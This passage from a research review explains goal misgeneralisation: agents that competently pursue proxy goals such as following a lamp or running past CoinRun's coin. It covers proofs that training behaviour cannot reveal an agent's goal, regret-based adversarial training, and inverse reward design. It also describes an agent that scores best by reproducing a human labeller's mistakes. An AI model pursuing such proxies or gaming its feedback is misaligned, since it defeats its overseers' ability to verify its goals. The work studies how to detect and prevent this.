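probability of reaching A = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. For each stage of training, the model adjusts the ten numbers in small steps to increase

P + τ × h(P),

where P is the probability of reaching the goal object. The entropy h(P) is largest at P = ½, so the second term keeps P from rising all the way to 1. Without a distractor, the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is about 0.7, which gives a value of about 1.4 and a probability of 81%.

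Each increase is divided between the goal's colour and shape according to their salience, which measures how readily the network learns to value them. The fitted saliences are roughly 9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. In a simplified example that starts from zero and ignores interactions between features, these saliences give the following values.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
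|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Red diamond only | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

Training on red crosses from scratch adds 1.4 in value, and two-thirds of that (about 0.93) goes to the cross. After training on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of 0.79 because it is red, so training on red crosses adds only 0.61, of which the cross gets 0.41. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage changes it. The example thus reproduces the persistence of early goals, the blocking of new ones and the effect of training order. Brown and Young point out that a standard theory of animal conditioning predicts similar blocking.

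In the full model, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. The model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. The table compares it with simpler versions. The error measures the difference between predicted and observed frequencies. The last column comes from fitting each model to all the agents, and again leaves out near-ties.

| Model | Error on new training histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted |
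|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The middle column is the most impressive, because the model predicted the effect of a second stage without being fitted to any agent that had one. The version that uses only the last stage predicts clearly worse, which confirms that early training still affects the agent. Ignoring the order of the stages makes the predictions only slightly worse, so order has a small effect over the whole set of agents, even though it has a large effect for some pairs of goals.

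The 87.7% somewhat overstates how well the model does. When Brown and Young leave out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescale the rest, the figure falls to 79.0%. This is more comparable to the 89.73% from the scores, which also covers only the choice between two objects. Using the training history instead of the agent's own choices therefore lowers the model's result by about ten percentage points.

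### Limits of a toy setting

These results come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Each agent comes from a single training run, so differences between agents may be partly due to chance. Brown and Young acknowledge these limits and add that summing the values of separate features may not work for goals with a more complicated structure.

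Most of the 276 choices also have no right answer. If the designer rewarded red crosses, neither a black cross nor a red ring is the intended goal. The study therefore shows how goals generalise, but it doesn't measure how often agents abandon an intended goal available to them.

The model is also difficult to use in practice because it needs a list of relevant features. Brown and Young had drawn their objects themselves, so they knew that only colour and shape distinguished them. An engineer who applied the model to the cleaning robot would have to think of putting lamps on the list before learning how strongly the robot values lit lamps compared with the named room.

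## Why behaviour in training cannot identify the goal

Moving the coin in CoinRun shows which goal an agent has learned, but only after the agent runs past the coin. A designer would rather know this beforehand, from the agent's training record. Friedl and colleagues prove that even a perfect training record isn't enough to identify the goal, even if every reward was correct. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real training methods satisfy the proof's premises.

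### The argument and its premises

In the formal setting, an agent supplies a policy for every distribution of situations that its environment might present. Training covers some of these distributions. Let U be the reward function for the intended goal and Ũ the one for a proxy goal. The argument has three premises:

1. **Ambiguity.** In every training distribution, U and Ũ have exactly the same optimal policies. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity.
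2. **Divergence.** In some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U.
3. **Indifference.** The training method may output any agent that is optimal for U in training.

Their Lemma 1 concludes that the method may output an agent that misgeneralises, pursuing Ũ competently in the new distribution.

Suppose the cleaning robot trains only on mornings when someone names room two and the lamp is on there. Later, someone names room two on a morning when the lamp is on in room six.

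| Situation | Robot's destination | Reward for the named room (U) | Reward for the lit room (Ũ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: lamp on in room two | Room two | 1 | 1 |
| Training: lamp on in room two | Room six | 0 | 0 |
| Training: lamp on in room two | Charger | 0 | 0 |
| New: lamp on in room six | Room two | 1 | 0 |
| New: lamp on in room six | Room six | 0 | 1 |
| New: lamp on in room six | Charger | 0 | 0 |

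An agent picks one destination for each situation, so there are nine possible agents. Three of them go to room two in training, which earns the highest possible reward. In the new situation, one of these three goes to room two, one stays on its charger, and one drives to room six. The one that drives to room six is optimal for the lit-room goal in both situations but earns nothing for the intended goal in the new one. A method that may output any of the three may output this agent, which proves the lemma for this example.

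The general proof works the same way. An agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere is also optimal for U in training (by ambiguity), so the method may output it (by indifference). This agent does very badly on U in the new distribution (by divergence).

Ambiguity is easy to satisfy, because the proof requires only that the two goals share one optimal policy in each training distribution. If deployment contains situations that never occur in training, there is always a reward function that agrees with the intended one throughout training and reverses it afterwards. One example is "go to the named room until the end of the year, then to the lit one". A million more mornings with the lamp in the named room would rule out neither this goal nor the goal of always going to the lit room.

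If an agent is exactly optimal, episodes in which two goals conflict can rule out one of them. Real agents are only nearly optimal, and if these episodes are rare enough, an agent can pursue the wrong goal in them and still be nearly optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this problem by changing the training objective.

Better feedback doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label in training is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" lead to the same answers there. The two goals lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training, the training does distinguish the two goals, but it favours the wrong one, because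 the agent scores best by reproducing the mistakes.

### Whether training is indifferent

Since ambiguity is so common, the argument depends mostly on the third premise. As a literal description of an algorithm, that premise is false, because a training run with fixed data, starting weights and random numbers produces one particular agent. Across many runs, some outcomes are also much more likely than others, as the experiments with coloured shapes in mazes showed.

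The model that Brown and Young fitted to those mazes illustrates how an algorithm can arrive at one of many equally good solutions. Any division of a red cross's value between "red" and "cross" earns the same reward, but training from a given starting point leads to only one division. Brown and Young show that this division is the equally good solution closest to the starting point, as measured in the model's internal coordinates.

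Friedl and colleagues define indifference more cautiously. A method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. This premise is much more plausible, because developers rarely know which of several equally successful agents training will produce. However, with this premise the lemma shows only that good behaviour in training doesn't let developers rule out a wrong goal. It assigns no probability to misgeneralisation, and would hold whether the failure occurred in nearly every run or in none.

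The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But the theorem behind this claim requires the method to be indifferent. A method whose feedback depends only on behaviour may not be, because its network or starting weights could favour one of two agents with identical scores.

Such a bias may also favour the wrong agent. Suppose training selects goals with probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the goal's shortest description. If "go to the lit room" takes three fewer bits to describe than "go to the named room", training selects it eight times as often.

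To guarantee the intended goal from a training method's bias, a designer would need an exact rule for which agent the method selects among those that do equally well in training, and a proof that the actual network and algorithm follow this rule after a finite amount of training. The rule would also have to rank the intended goal above every proxy that does badly in deployment, including proxies that nobody has thought of. A probabilistic guarantee could be enough, such as a proof that training selects a harmful proxy in at most 1% of runs.

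Brown and Young's model of one kind of network is only a start on the first step. Friedl and colleagues give a simpler example of a method that isn't indifferent, which is to keep training until the agent passes a performance threshold. That method would rule out a robot that can't find room two in training, but not one that gets there by following the lamp.

### What past choices reveal about future ones

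Even without a guarantee for the training method, an observer might try to predict the finished agent's behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer from an agent's past choices about its choices under changed conditions. They begin by assuming, in the observer's favour, that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal model of cause and effect, and that this model correctly predicts what each action does in the training conditions. They also assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function.

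Even then, the observer may be unable to predict anything. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In training, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of the patients have blood pressure at a particular level. The AI then moves to a group of patients who take a second drug that always keeps their blood pressure at that level.

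Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the training data equally well. In one, A would now help 20% of patients and B 80%, while in the other, A would help 80% and B 40%. The AI's choice depends on which model it has learned, and we can't tell which from its record.

They also prove exactly when an observer can rule a choice out. If the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can be sure that it won't choose A when

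P_B(level, recovers) + P_A(level, does not recover) > 1.

The first term is the share of patients given B in training who had the relevant blood pressure and recovered. The second is the share of those given A who had that blood pressure and did not recover. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so A remains possible. The corresponding sum for ruling out B is only 0.2.

If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of the training patients already had the relevant level. Suppose 90% had it, and among them B helped 80% and A helped 20%. The sum is then 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44, and the observer can rule out A. Data from several sets of conditions can narrow the possibilities further. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, no amount of training data rules out either treatment.

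These results assume that the observer knows the AI's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that maximises its own notion of health, which may differ from recorded recovery. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, every choice remains possible. They therefore try assuming that a patient who has recovered also counts as healthy for the AI with probability at least α. The lowest possible advantage of B over A, in the AI's own estimate, is then

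α × P_B(level, recovers) − 1.

With α = 0.9 this is −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the observer knows the goal. Since the expression can never be positive, this assumption alone can't rule out A, even with α = 1. The AI might also count every patient who hasn't recovered as healthy, and so see no advantage in B.

The observer needs a second assumption, for example that the AI counts such a patient as healthy with probability at most β. By the same reasoning, the condition for ruling out A becomes

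α × P_B(level, recovers) + (1 − β) × P_A(level, does not recover) > 1.

In the hypothetical case where 90% of patients had the relevant blood pressure, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 give about 1.3, so the observer can still rule out A. Imperfect knowledge of the goal can therefore be enough if the new conditions were common in training. In this example, the proxy has to correlate with the intended utility only in training, and the bound allows for the correlation to break down later. Friedl and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, as limited to proxies that stay correlated with the intended utility under the shift.

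The lamp-following robot's match in training is perfect, with α = 1 and β = 0, because reaching the lit room always meant reaching the named one. But the lamp was never on in the wrong room, so that condition had a share of zero in training and both terms are zero. The observer therefore can't rule out that the robot will go to room six.

### What a capable agent must know

In the medical example where the goal was known, the observer was uncertain only about what the AI believed. Under suitable conditions, an observer can infer an agent's knowledge of its environment quite precisely from its choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that follow a wide range of instructions.

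They assume a finite environment in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. An instruction is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every instruction, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate the probability P of any transition from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

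√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The method relies on asking the agent to choose. Suppose a swing door opens on 70% of pushes. The observer offers the robot two ways to succeed:

- turn left first, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most k times;
- turn right first, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than k times.

A robot that always picks the more likely option turns right for every k up to 34 and left from 35 onwards. The observer sees the switch at 35 and estimates the probability as 35/50, or 70%. A less reliable robot may switch slightly too early or too late. These instructions have 101 subgoals, two for each push and one for the first turn. With δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.07.

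The robot's policy contains the probability, even if the robot never calculated it explicitly. Longer instructions reveal more about the transition probabilities, while a policy that is optimal only for immediate outcomes reveals nothing about them. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some instructions, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The estimates of the transition probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to follow longer instructions.

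Following new instructions in one environment takes less knowledge than coping with a changed environment. Transition probabilities generally don't show which of two variables that change together causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can reach any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which is the cause. It needs to know this if someone changes one of the variables directly, as the second drug changes blood pressure.

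*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below ½. The limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin between left and right would always have at least half the best chance of success, which satisfies δ = ½, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

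The theorem also holds for agents that see only part of the state, but the instructions must refer to the true state, so an agent may follow one without being able to tell that it has succeeded. If instructions refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying environment. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't act at random, choices between two sequences are enough, so the agent has to handle far fewer instructions.

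The other extension casts doubt on whether any real agent is competent enough. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent chooses actions deterministically from the current state and goal, and is less than optimal, no failure rate δ below 1 holds for instructions of every length. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete each stage is less than half as likely as the best one to complete 69 stages in a row.

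The method certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In experiments with instructions of depth 100, the bound on the error was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem. But deciding which transitions to certify requires the true transition probabilities or good estimates of them, so the method checks what an agent knows about an environment that the examiner already understands.

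Lu and colleagues tested an agent in a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they placed these at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent planned with an explicit model of the maze, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a neural network without such a model.

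### Why knowledge does not reveal the goal

In all these world-model theorems, the observer supplies the goal. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a model of the environment and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Their method recovers the model from a policy and the goals given to it.

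The theorem assumes that the agent competently pursues the goals it receives, and doesn't establish whether the agent will still do so in another building. It also doesn't determine what the agent does without a given goal. Two robots could follow every instruction equally well and yield the same estimate for the swing door, but without instructions, one might stay on its charger while the other looks for lit rooms. Even a robot that always chose the *less* likely option would switch direction at k = 35, so its choices would contain the same information about the door.

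An observer could use the recovered model to infer the goal through inverse reinforcement learning. But Richens and colleagues note that this method can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behaviour in several environments. If the lamp is on in the named room in all of them, the observer still can't tell the two goals apart.

When an agent fails, it can also be hard to tell whether it has the wrong goal or a wrong belief. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour is nearly optimal. A robot that drives to room six when someone names room two may be following the lamp, or it may have the two rooms mixed up on its map. To test this, the observer could name room two again with every lamp off, since a robot with the wrong map would still drive to room six.

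## Training against the worst case: minimax regret

Training would correct a cleaning robot that follows lamps if the training included enough mornings when the lamp was on in the wrong room. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a way to find such training situations, called levels, automatically. They train the agent against an adversary, an algorithm that searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, so nobody has to identify the lamp as a problem beforehand.

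### A shift that separates two goals

In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never counts against the proxy. In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best intended return by more than C. A proxy-distinguishing shift is a change of distribution that makes distinguishing levels more common after training. Four quantities describe it:

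- α is the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution.
- β is their larger share in the deployment distribution.
- C is the loss that pursuing the proxy can cause in such a level, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- ε is the tolerance of training. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the theory lets it produce any policy that scores within ε of the best on the training objective.

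For example, let α = 1%, β = 100%, C = 0.8 and ε = 0.02 (2% of the largest possible return). The lamp is then on in the wrong room on 1% of training mornings and on every morning in deployment.

### Why a high average return is not enough

Domain randomisation maximises average return over a fixed training distribution. Under Theorem 1, this objective permits goal misgeneralisation whenever α ≤ ε. At least one policy then comes within ε of the best average return in training, but in deployment it is optimal for the proxy goal and falls short on the intended goal by more than βC.

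In the example, this policy is a robot that always drives to the lit room:

1. On 99% of training mornings, the lit room is the named room, so the robot loses nothing.
2. On the other 1%, it can lose at most 1, the entire return. Its average shortfall in training is therefore at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance of 0.02.
3. In deployment, it loses more than 0.8 every morning.

The theorem shows only that the objective can't rule out this robot, not that training will produce it. The training data contain some evidence against the proxy, but too little to matter at this tolerance.

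Training on a larger share α of distinguishing levels would help. Regret is never negative, so a policy within ε of the best average return can fall short by at most ε/α on average in those levels. With ε = 0.02, this limit is 2 at α = 1%, which rules out no policy. At α = 10% it is 0.2, which rules out a robot that loses 0.8 in every such level. But to raise α by hand, the designer has to know which levels to add.

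### What a low worst-case regret guarantees

Minimax regret training tries to find the policy π with the lowest worst-case regret:

worst-case regret of π = max over Λ of the average regret of π under Λ,

where Λ can be any distribution over the level space. If the policy sees the whole level, the lowest achievable value is zero, because a single policy can act optimally in each level. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε under every distribution, including the deployment distribution. This is Theorem 2, and α does not appear in it.

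The lamp-following robot fails this test because an adversary that chooses only distinguishing levels raises the robot's regret above 0.8, and the tolerance is 0.02. Any policy that passes has regret of at most 0.02 in deployment. This limit holds for each level separately, because the adversary can put all the probability on a single level, whereas a PAC-Bayes certificate bounds only an average over levels.

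The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every distribution must be within ε of the lowest worst-case regret. Finding such a policy is harder than proving these results.

A weaker adversary loosens the guarantee. If it finds only levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the limit rises to ε + η. With η = 0.1, the robot could lose 0.12 in deployment. If the adversary misses the distinguishing levels, η is about 0.8 and the guarantee no longer rules out lamp-following.

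Hidden information also weakens the guarantee. Suppose some buildings have two identical doors, one of which leads to a dead end, and the robot can't tell which. Choosing at random gives a regret of 0.5, and no policy can do better in the worst case. Reducing regret below 0.5 in other buildings then doesn't improve the training objective, so the limit for ordinary buildings becomes 0.52. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refined objective can fix this by continuing to improve the policy in other buildings once the worst-case regret can't fall further.

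Choosing levels by lowest return instead of highest regret can fill training with levels that no agent can solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. In most runs, walls cut off the cheese in about 80% of the adversary's levels, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator. The agents learned almost nothing and did badly even in ordinary mazes. Using regret avoids this problem because even the best policy earns nothing in an unsolvable maze, so the regret there is zero.

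### How an adversary finds levels

Dennis and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2020 and called it unsupervised environment design. Their method, PAIRED, trains a level generator and a second agent alongside the main agent. The generator earns reward for levels where the second agent does much better than the main one. *PACE* (2026) describes PAIRED as the first principled method of its kind.

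Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two later methods that keep a store of difficult levels instead. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) alternates between two activities:

- It draws new levels from the training distribution, runs the current agent in them without training, and estimates its regret. The levels with the highest regret go into the store, which held 4,096 levels in these experiments.
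- It draws levels from the store, trains the agent on them, and updates their regret estimates.

Suppose PLR draws 100,000 levels for the cleaning robot, and the lamp is on in the wrong room in 1% of them. If the robot does well on all the others, a store of 1,000 levels can fill with just these cases. The robot then trains only on those levels until its regret on them falls.

PLR can only replay levels it has already drawn. ACCEL also edits stored levels at random, for instance by removing a wall or moving the starting position, and keeps the edited levels that have high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could make new distinguishing levels from existing ones, but not from non-distinguishing levels.

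Both methods require the best achievable return in each level to calculate regret. One estimate of regret, called max-latest, subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the best return exactly, which was possible only because their mazes were small.

### Results in three mazes

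The three environments are variations on the original maze experiments, built on a 13 by 13 grid. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels agents needed to learn the intended goal under ordinary training.

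| Environment | Most training levels | Test levels | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect too many keys | 10% |

When the shares were lower than these, the agents still did well in ordinary mazes. In the test mazes they competently went to the corner or the dish, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn.

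The adversarial methods needed far fewer distinguishing levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all of them learned to find it with only 1% of training levels distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every tested share of distinguishing levels above zero. PLR with max-latest estimates was the least robust of the adversarial methods. Every method had a blind spot when the share was zero and edits couldn't create distinguishing levels.

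Ordinary training can partly catch up by running longer, as expected if more training lowers ε. With cheese on a dish and a share of 0.1%, it gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most adversarial methods did after 200 million.

The thresholds of 1% and 10% are specific to these mazes. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels fixed much of the problem. Small changes to the agent's input also affect the result. The dish appeared in six layers of the input and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish only one layer too, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares.

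The adversarial agents also failed to reach the low regret that Theorem 2 requires in every level. When the researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one maze, some agents failed at particular positions but succeeded at others nearby.

### When the regret estimate misleads the adversary

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with max-latest estimates did worse than ordinary training. The test levels contain few chests, so an agent rarely achieves a high return on them by accident. The highest return on record is therefore too low, which makes the estimated regret too low as well.

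Suppose the best possible return in a level with three chests is 2.8, and an agent that spends too long collecting keys usually earns 1.5. If the agent's highest return so far is 1.6, max-latest estimates a regret of 0.1, although the true regret is 1.3. In a level with ten chests, where the agent usually earns 2.4 and once earned 2.8, the estimate is 0.4. The adversary therefore chooses the ten-chest level, which does nothing to correct the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that these poor estimates harmed ACCEL more than PLR because ACCEL also made edited copies of the levels it had wrongly chosen. ACCEL did well in this environment when it used the exact regret.

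### Levels that exist and rewards that are right

The guarantee covers only levels in the level space, so it can't help if the simulator always puts the lamp in the named room.

But the designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal if the simulator is flexible enough. In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese, separate it from the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then filled its store with distinguishing levels, and the agent learned the intended goal even when the training distribution contained no such levels. This worked with both regret estimates. Someone still had to write an edit that could move the cheese, and the right edit may be harder to think of when the relevant feature is something like an office lamp.

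The reward function also has to be right in those rare levels, because the adversary uses it to calculate regret. Suppose it mistakenly rewards the robot for reaching the lit room whenever the corridor is dark. A robot that correctly goes to the named room would then have high regret in dark corridors, and the adversary would replay those levels until the robot went to the lit room instead. Adversarial training would thus repeatedly expose the robot to a mistake that it might hardly ever encounter in ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave it to future work to treat the goal as uncertain in such cases.

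### Better estimates of regret

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) explains why two common estimates of regret tend to miss the hardest levels. Positive value loss measures how much better the agent does than its value network predicted, and counts worse results as zero. The agent usually does worse than predicted on a difficult level, so the level gets a low score. Maximum Monte Carlo, which resembles max-latest, gives a high score only if at least one run had a high return, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

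Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, identifies moments when the agent reached a promising position and then did badly. If the value network rates a position at 0.9 and the agent ends up with 0.2, the agent could probably have got a better return. They tested this in mazes where a locked door may block the way, so the agent must first fetch a key. Random generation rarely produces such mazes. PLR did extremely poorly on them with either of the older estimates and much better with the new one.

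In larger mazes, PLR and ACCEL did worse even with the new estimate, because useful levels were harder to find at random. Mead and colleagues got better results with a trained generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it, but training took about four times as long. These tests measured whether agents could use keys, not whether they had learned the wrong goal.

The method has a further weakness when the agent has learned the wrong goal. To avoid unsolvable levels, it gives a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. A robot that *always* followed the lamp would never succeed on a morning when the lamp was on in the wrong room, so the method would discard the level that could correct it. Max-latest fails in the same way, since the highest return and the current return are both zero. PAIRED could also fail if its second agent had learned to follow the lamp.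 All three methods depend on some agent occasionally doing the right thing, even by accident, which is likely in a small maze but much less likely in a long task.

Training a separate agent to the optimum in each level would avoid this. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that does so, FARR, but notes that it leaves far fewer updates for the main agent within the same budget. Averages can also be hard to estimate accurately when results are random. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), misestimated regret can lead the adversary to overemphasise tasks in which the agent did badly only by chance.

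### Whether training reaches a low worst-case regret

Even with exact regret, training the agent and the adversary against each other might never converge. The early guarantees for PAIRED and PLR apply only if the two reach an equilibrium, where neither can improve while the other stays the same. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof of convergence. In its method, the adversary assigns a probability to every level in a fixed, finite set. It updates these probabilities much faster than the agent learns, and a bonus for variety stops it from concentrating on a single level.

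At some point in training, the agent provably reaches a policy that small changes to its network can't improve by more than a chosen amount. Halving this amount can take up to 16 times as many steps. The policy is only locally optimal, so its worst-case regret may still be high. For example, a robot could get stuck following lamps if every small change to its network made it worse at driving without making it better at finding the named room. The proof therefore doesn't establish the low worst-case regret that Theorem 2 requires.

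In practice, Monette and colleagues departed from the proof by replacing levels during training and using a different learning algorithm. In small mazes where they could calculate regret exactly, their version did much better than other methods on the hardest solvable levels.

The agent can also lose its ability to learn from the levels it receives. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, trained agents on simulated physics puzzles. On the most complex puzzles, PLR kept replaying levels that the agent rarely solved, while the agent's weights grew and its predictions of return became less reliable. Limiting the size of the weights and changing how the agent predicted returns improved results with PLR, ACCEL and a third method, without any change to the rule for choosing levels. Poor results with an adversarial method therefore don't always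 mean that the adversary chose levels badly.

Some of the gains from adversarial training may also come simply from starting on easy levels. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. Because ACCEL begins with easy levels and PLR does not, the study included a control that trains on random easy terrain without an adversary. The table shows success rates for one of the robots, the Unitree Go1.

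| Training method | Random, fairly easy terrain | Types of terrain absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Random terrain | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Random easy terrain | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% |

On fairly easy terrain, the control did better than either adversarial method. On new types of terrain, ACCEL had a higher average than the control for all five robots, so its choice of levels probably helped there. No method was among the best for every robot and every test, and none succeeded more than 59% of the time on new types of terrain. Some of that terrain may have been impassable, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean high regret. The task was to walk without falling, so these results give no evidence about wrong goals.

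### How much harm a small regret allows

Suppose training did produce a robot with a regret of at most 0.02 in every level. This bound compares the robot only with the best possible policy, and Marklund and colleagues object that such comparisons can't distinguish a suboptimal result from a catastrophic one. In an invented example, the best robot scores 1, and an office without a robot scores 0.99 because its human cleaners already do a good job. A robot that scores 0.98 meets the bound but leaves the office worse off than having no robot. A robot that works perfectly 98% of the time and scores 0 otherwise also meets the bound.

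Marklund and colleagues propose measuring how bad an outcome is with a second reference point, below the value of having no agent. This is orthogonal value, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A broken vase is only slightly worse than having no agent, while a catastrophe takes things much of the way down to orthogonal value. If orthogonal value in the example is 0.2, an average score of 0.98 is far from catastrophic. But a malicious agent could do much more damage than an indifferent one. If 0 on the scale represents such deliberate damage, orthogonal value might be as high as 0.985, and a regret of 0.02 would then be enough to undo everything people had achieved in the office.

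## Keeping several candidate goals and asking for help

Adversarial training can correct a wrong goal only if the simulator can produce levels that expose it and the reward function is right in those levels. Otherwise, the information that separates the intended goal from the proxy has to come from elsewhere, such as the designer, another model, or a supervisor who is available while the agent works. The agent also needs a way to notice when it doesn't know what people want.

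### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as its definition. Designers usually write a reward function with certain training situations in mind, so the paper's central assumption is that they are more likely to choose one that leads to behaviour they consider good in the training environment.

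Rewards in this work are weighted sums of features. Let w be one candidate for the weights the designer really has in mind, and let φ̃ be the average feature totals of an agent that follows the written reward in training. Then

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of the candidate, and β measures how skilled the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the exponential term over every reward function the designer could have written, so scoring all behaviour highly does not make a candidate more probable.

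In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, but forgets that the robot might meet lava. The training map has no lava, so the lava feature is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight therefore affects neither the exponential term nor Z(w), and the written reward provides no evidence about it. The robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

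To act on this uncertainty, the robot draws a sample of candidate weights and chooses the path with the highest total reward when each step gets the lowest reward any candidate assigns it. In small grid worlds with a feature for each type of terrain, this reliably kept the robot off the lava. It also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each cell and no lava feature. It worked less well when the written reward relied on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. Those labels are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements, which made it harder for the robot to infer what the designer wanted and how uncertain to be about it.

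In another test, which resembles the lamp problem, two sensors always agreed in training, but in some new cells one sensor detected the target and the other detected grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

The cleaning robot may not have such an option. Suppose someone names room two while the lamp is on in room six, and the robot assigns equal probability to the goals "go to the named room" and "go to the lit room". Going to either room earns 1 under one goal and 0 under the other, so both choices have a worst case of 0. If driving reduces the reward by any amount, the robot stays on its charger.

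Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to improving on this. Their method also needs a prior that includes a good approximation of the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also assumes such a prior.

### One question about the coin

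Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea of several reward hypotheses to the game in which agents run past the coin. Their method has five steps:

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the far right.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, and save the images from the first 50 steps of each. The agent receives no rewards here.
3. Use an algorithm called ACE to compare these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training. ACE produces two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
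4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each candidate, and ask which is correct.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen candidate as the reward.

A "prudent" version maximises the average of the two candidates without asking. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels.

| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with jumps, whatever it sees | 55.50% |
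| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Two candidates, no question (prudent) | 65.42% |
| Two candidates, one human answer | 71.70% |

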